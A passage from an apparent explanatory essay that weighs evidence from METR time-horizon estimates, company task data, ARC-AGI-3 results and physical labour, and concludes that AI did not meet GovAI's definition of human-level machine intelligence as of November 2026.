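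Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the difference is that METR times programmers with general skills, while someone who knows a particular system can be up to ten times faster. The rest is probably because real work is messier. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas goals at work often change and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did a job well.

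High test scores don't settle the question either. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, and 99.9% when it used OpenAI's features for managing its context. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

Most of these objections compare AI with trained professionals. They therefore count less against GovAI's definition than against the one researchers saw in 2019, which referred to the median paid worker. Most people would also fail Epoch's standard for an employee.

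Physical work is a more serious obstacle because the median human is hard to beat at it. Most adults can clean a kitchen, make a bed, carry boxes up a narrow staircase or help an elderly person get dressed. Huge numbers of people are paid to do this work, so a machine that cannot do it falls short of "almost all" economically relevant tasks, however good it is at mathematics. On the evidence available in November 2026, AI does not meet GovAI's definition.

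The public's forecast of 2028 is about two years away. METR said in its Anthropic report that it had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion. But to meet GovAI's definition of HLMI by 2028, robots would have to become better than ordinary people at most household, care and building work, so progress in software alone would not be enough.
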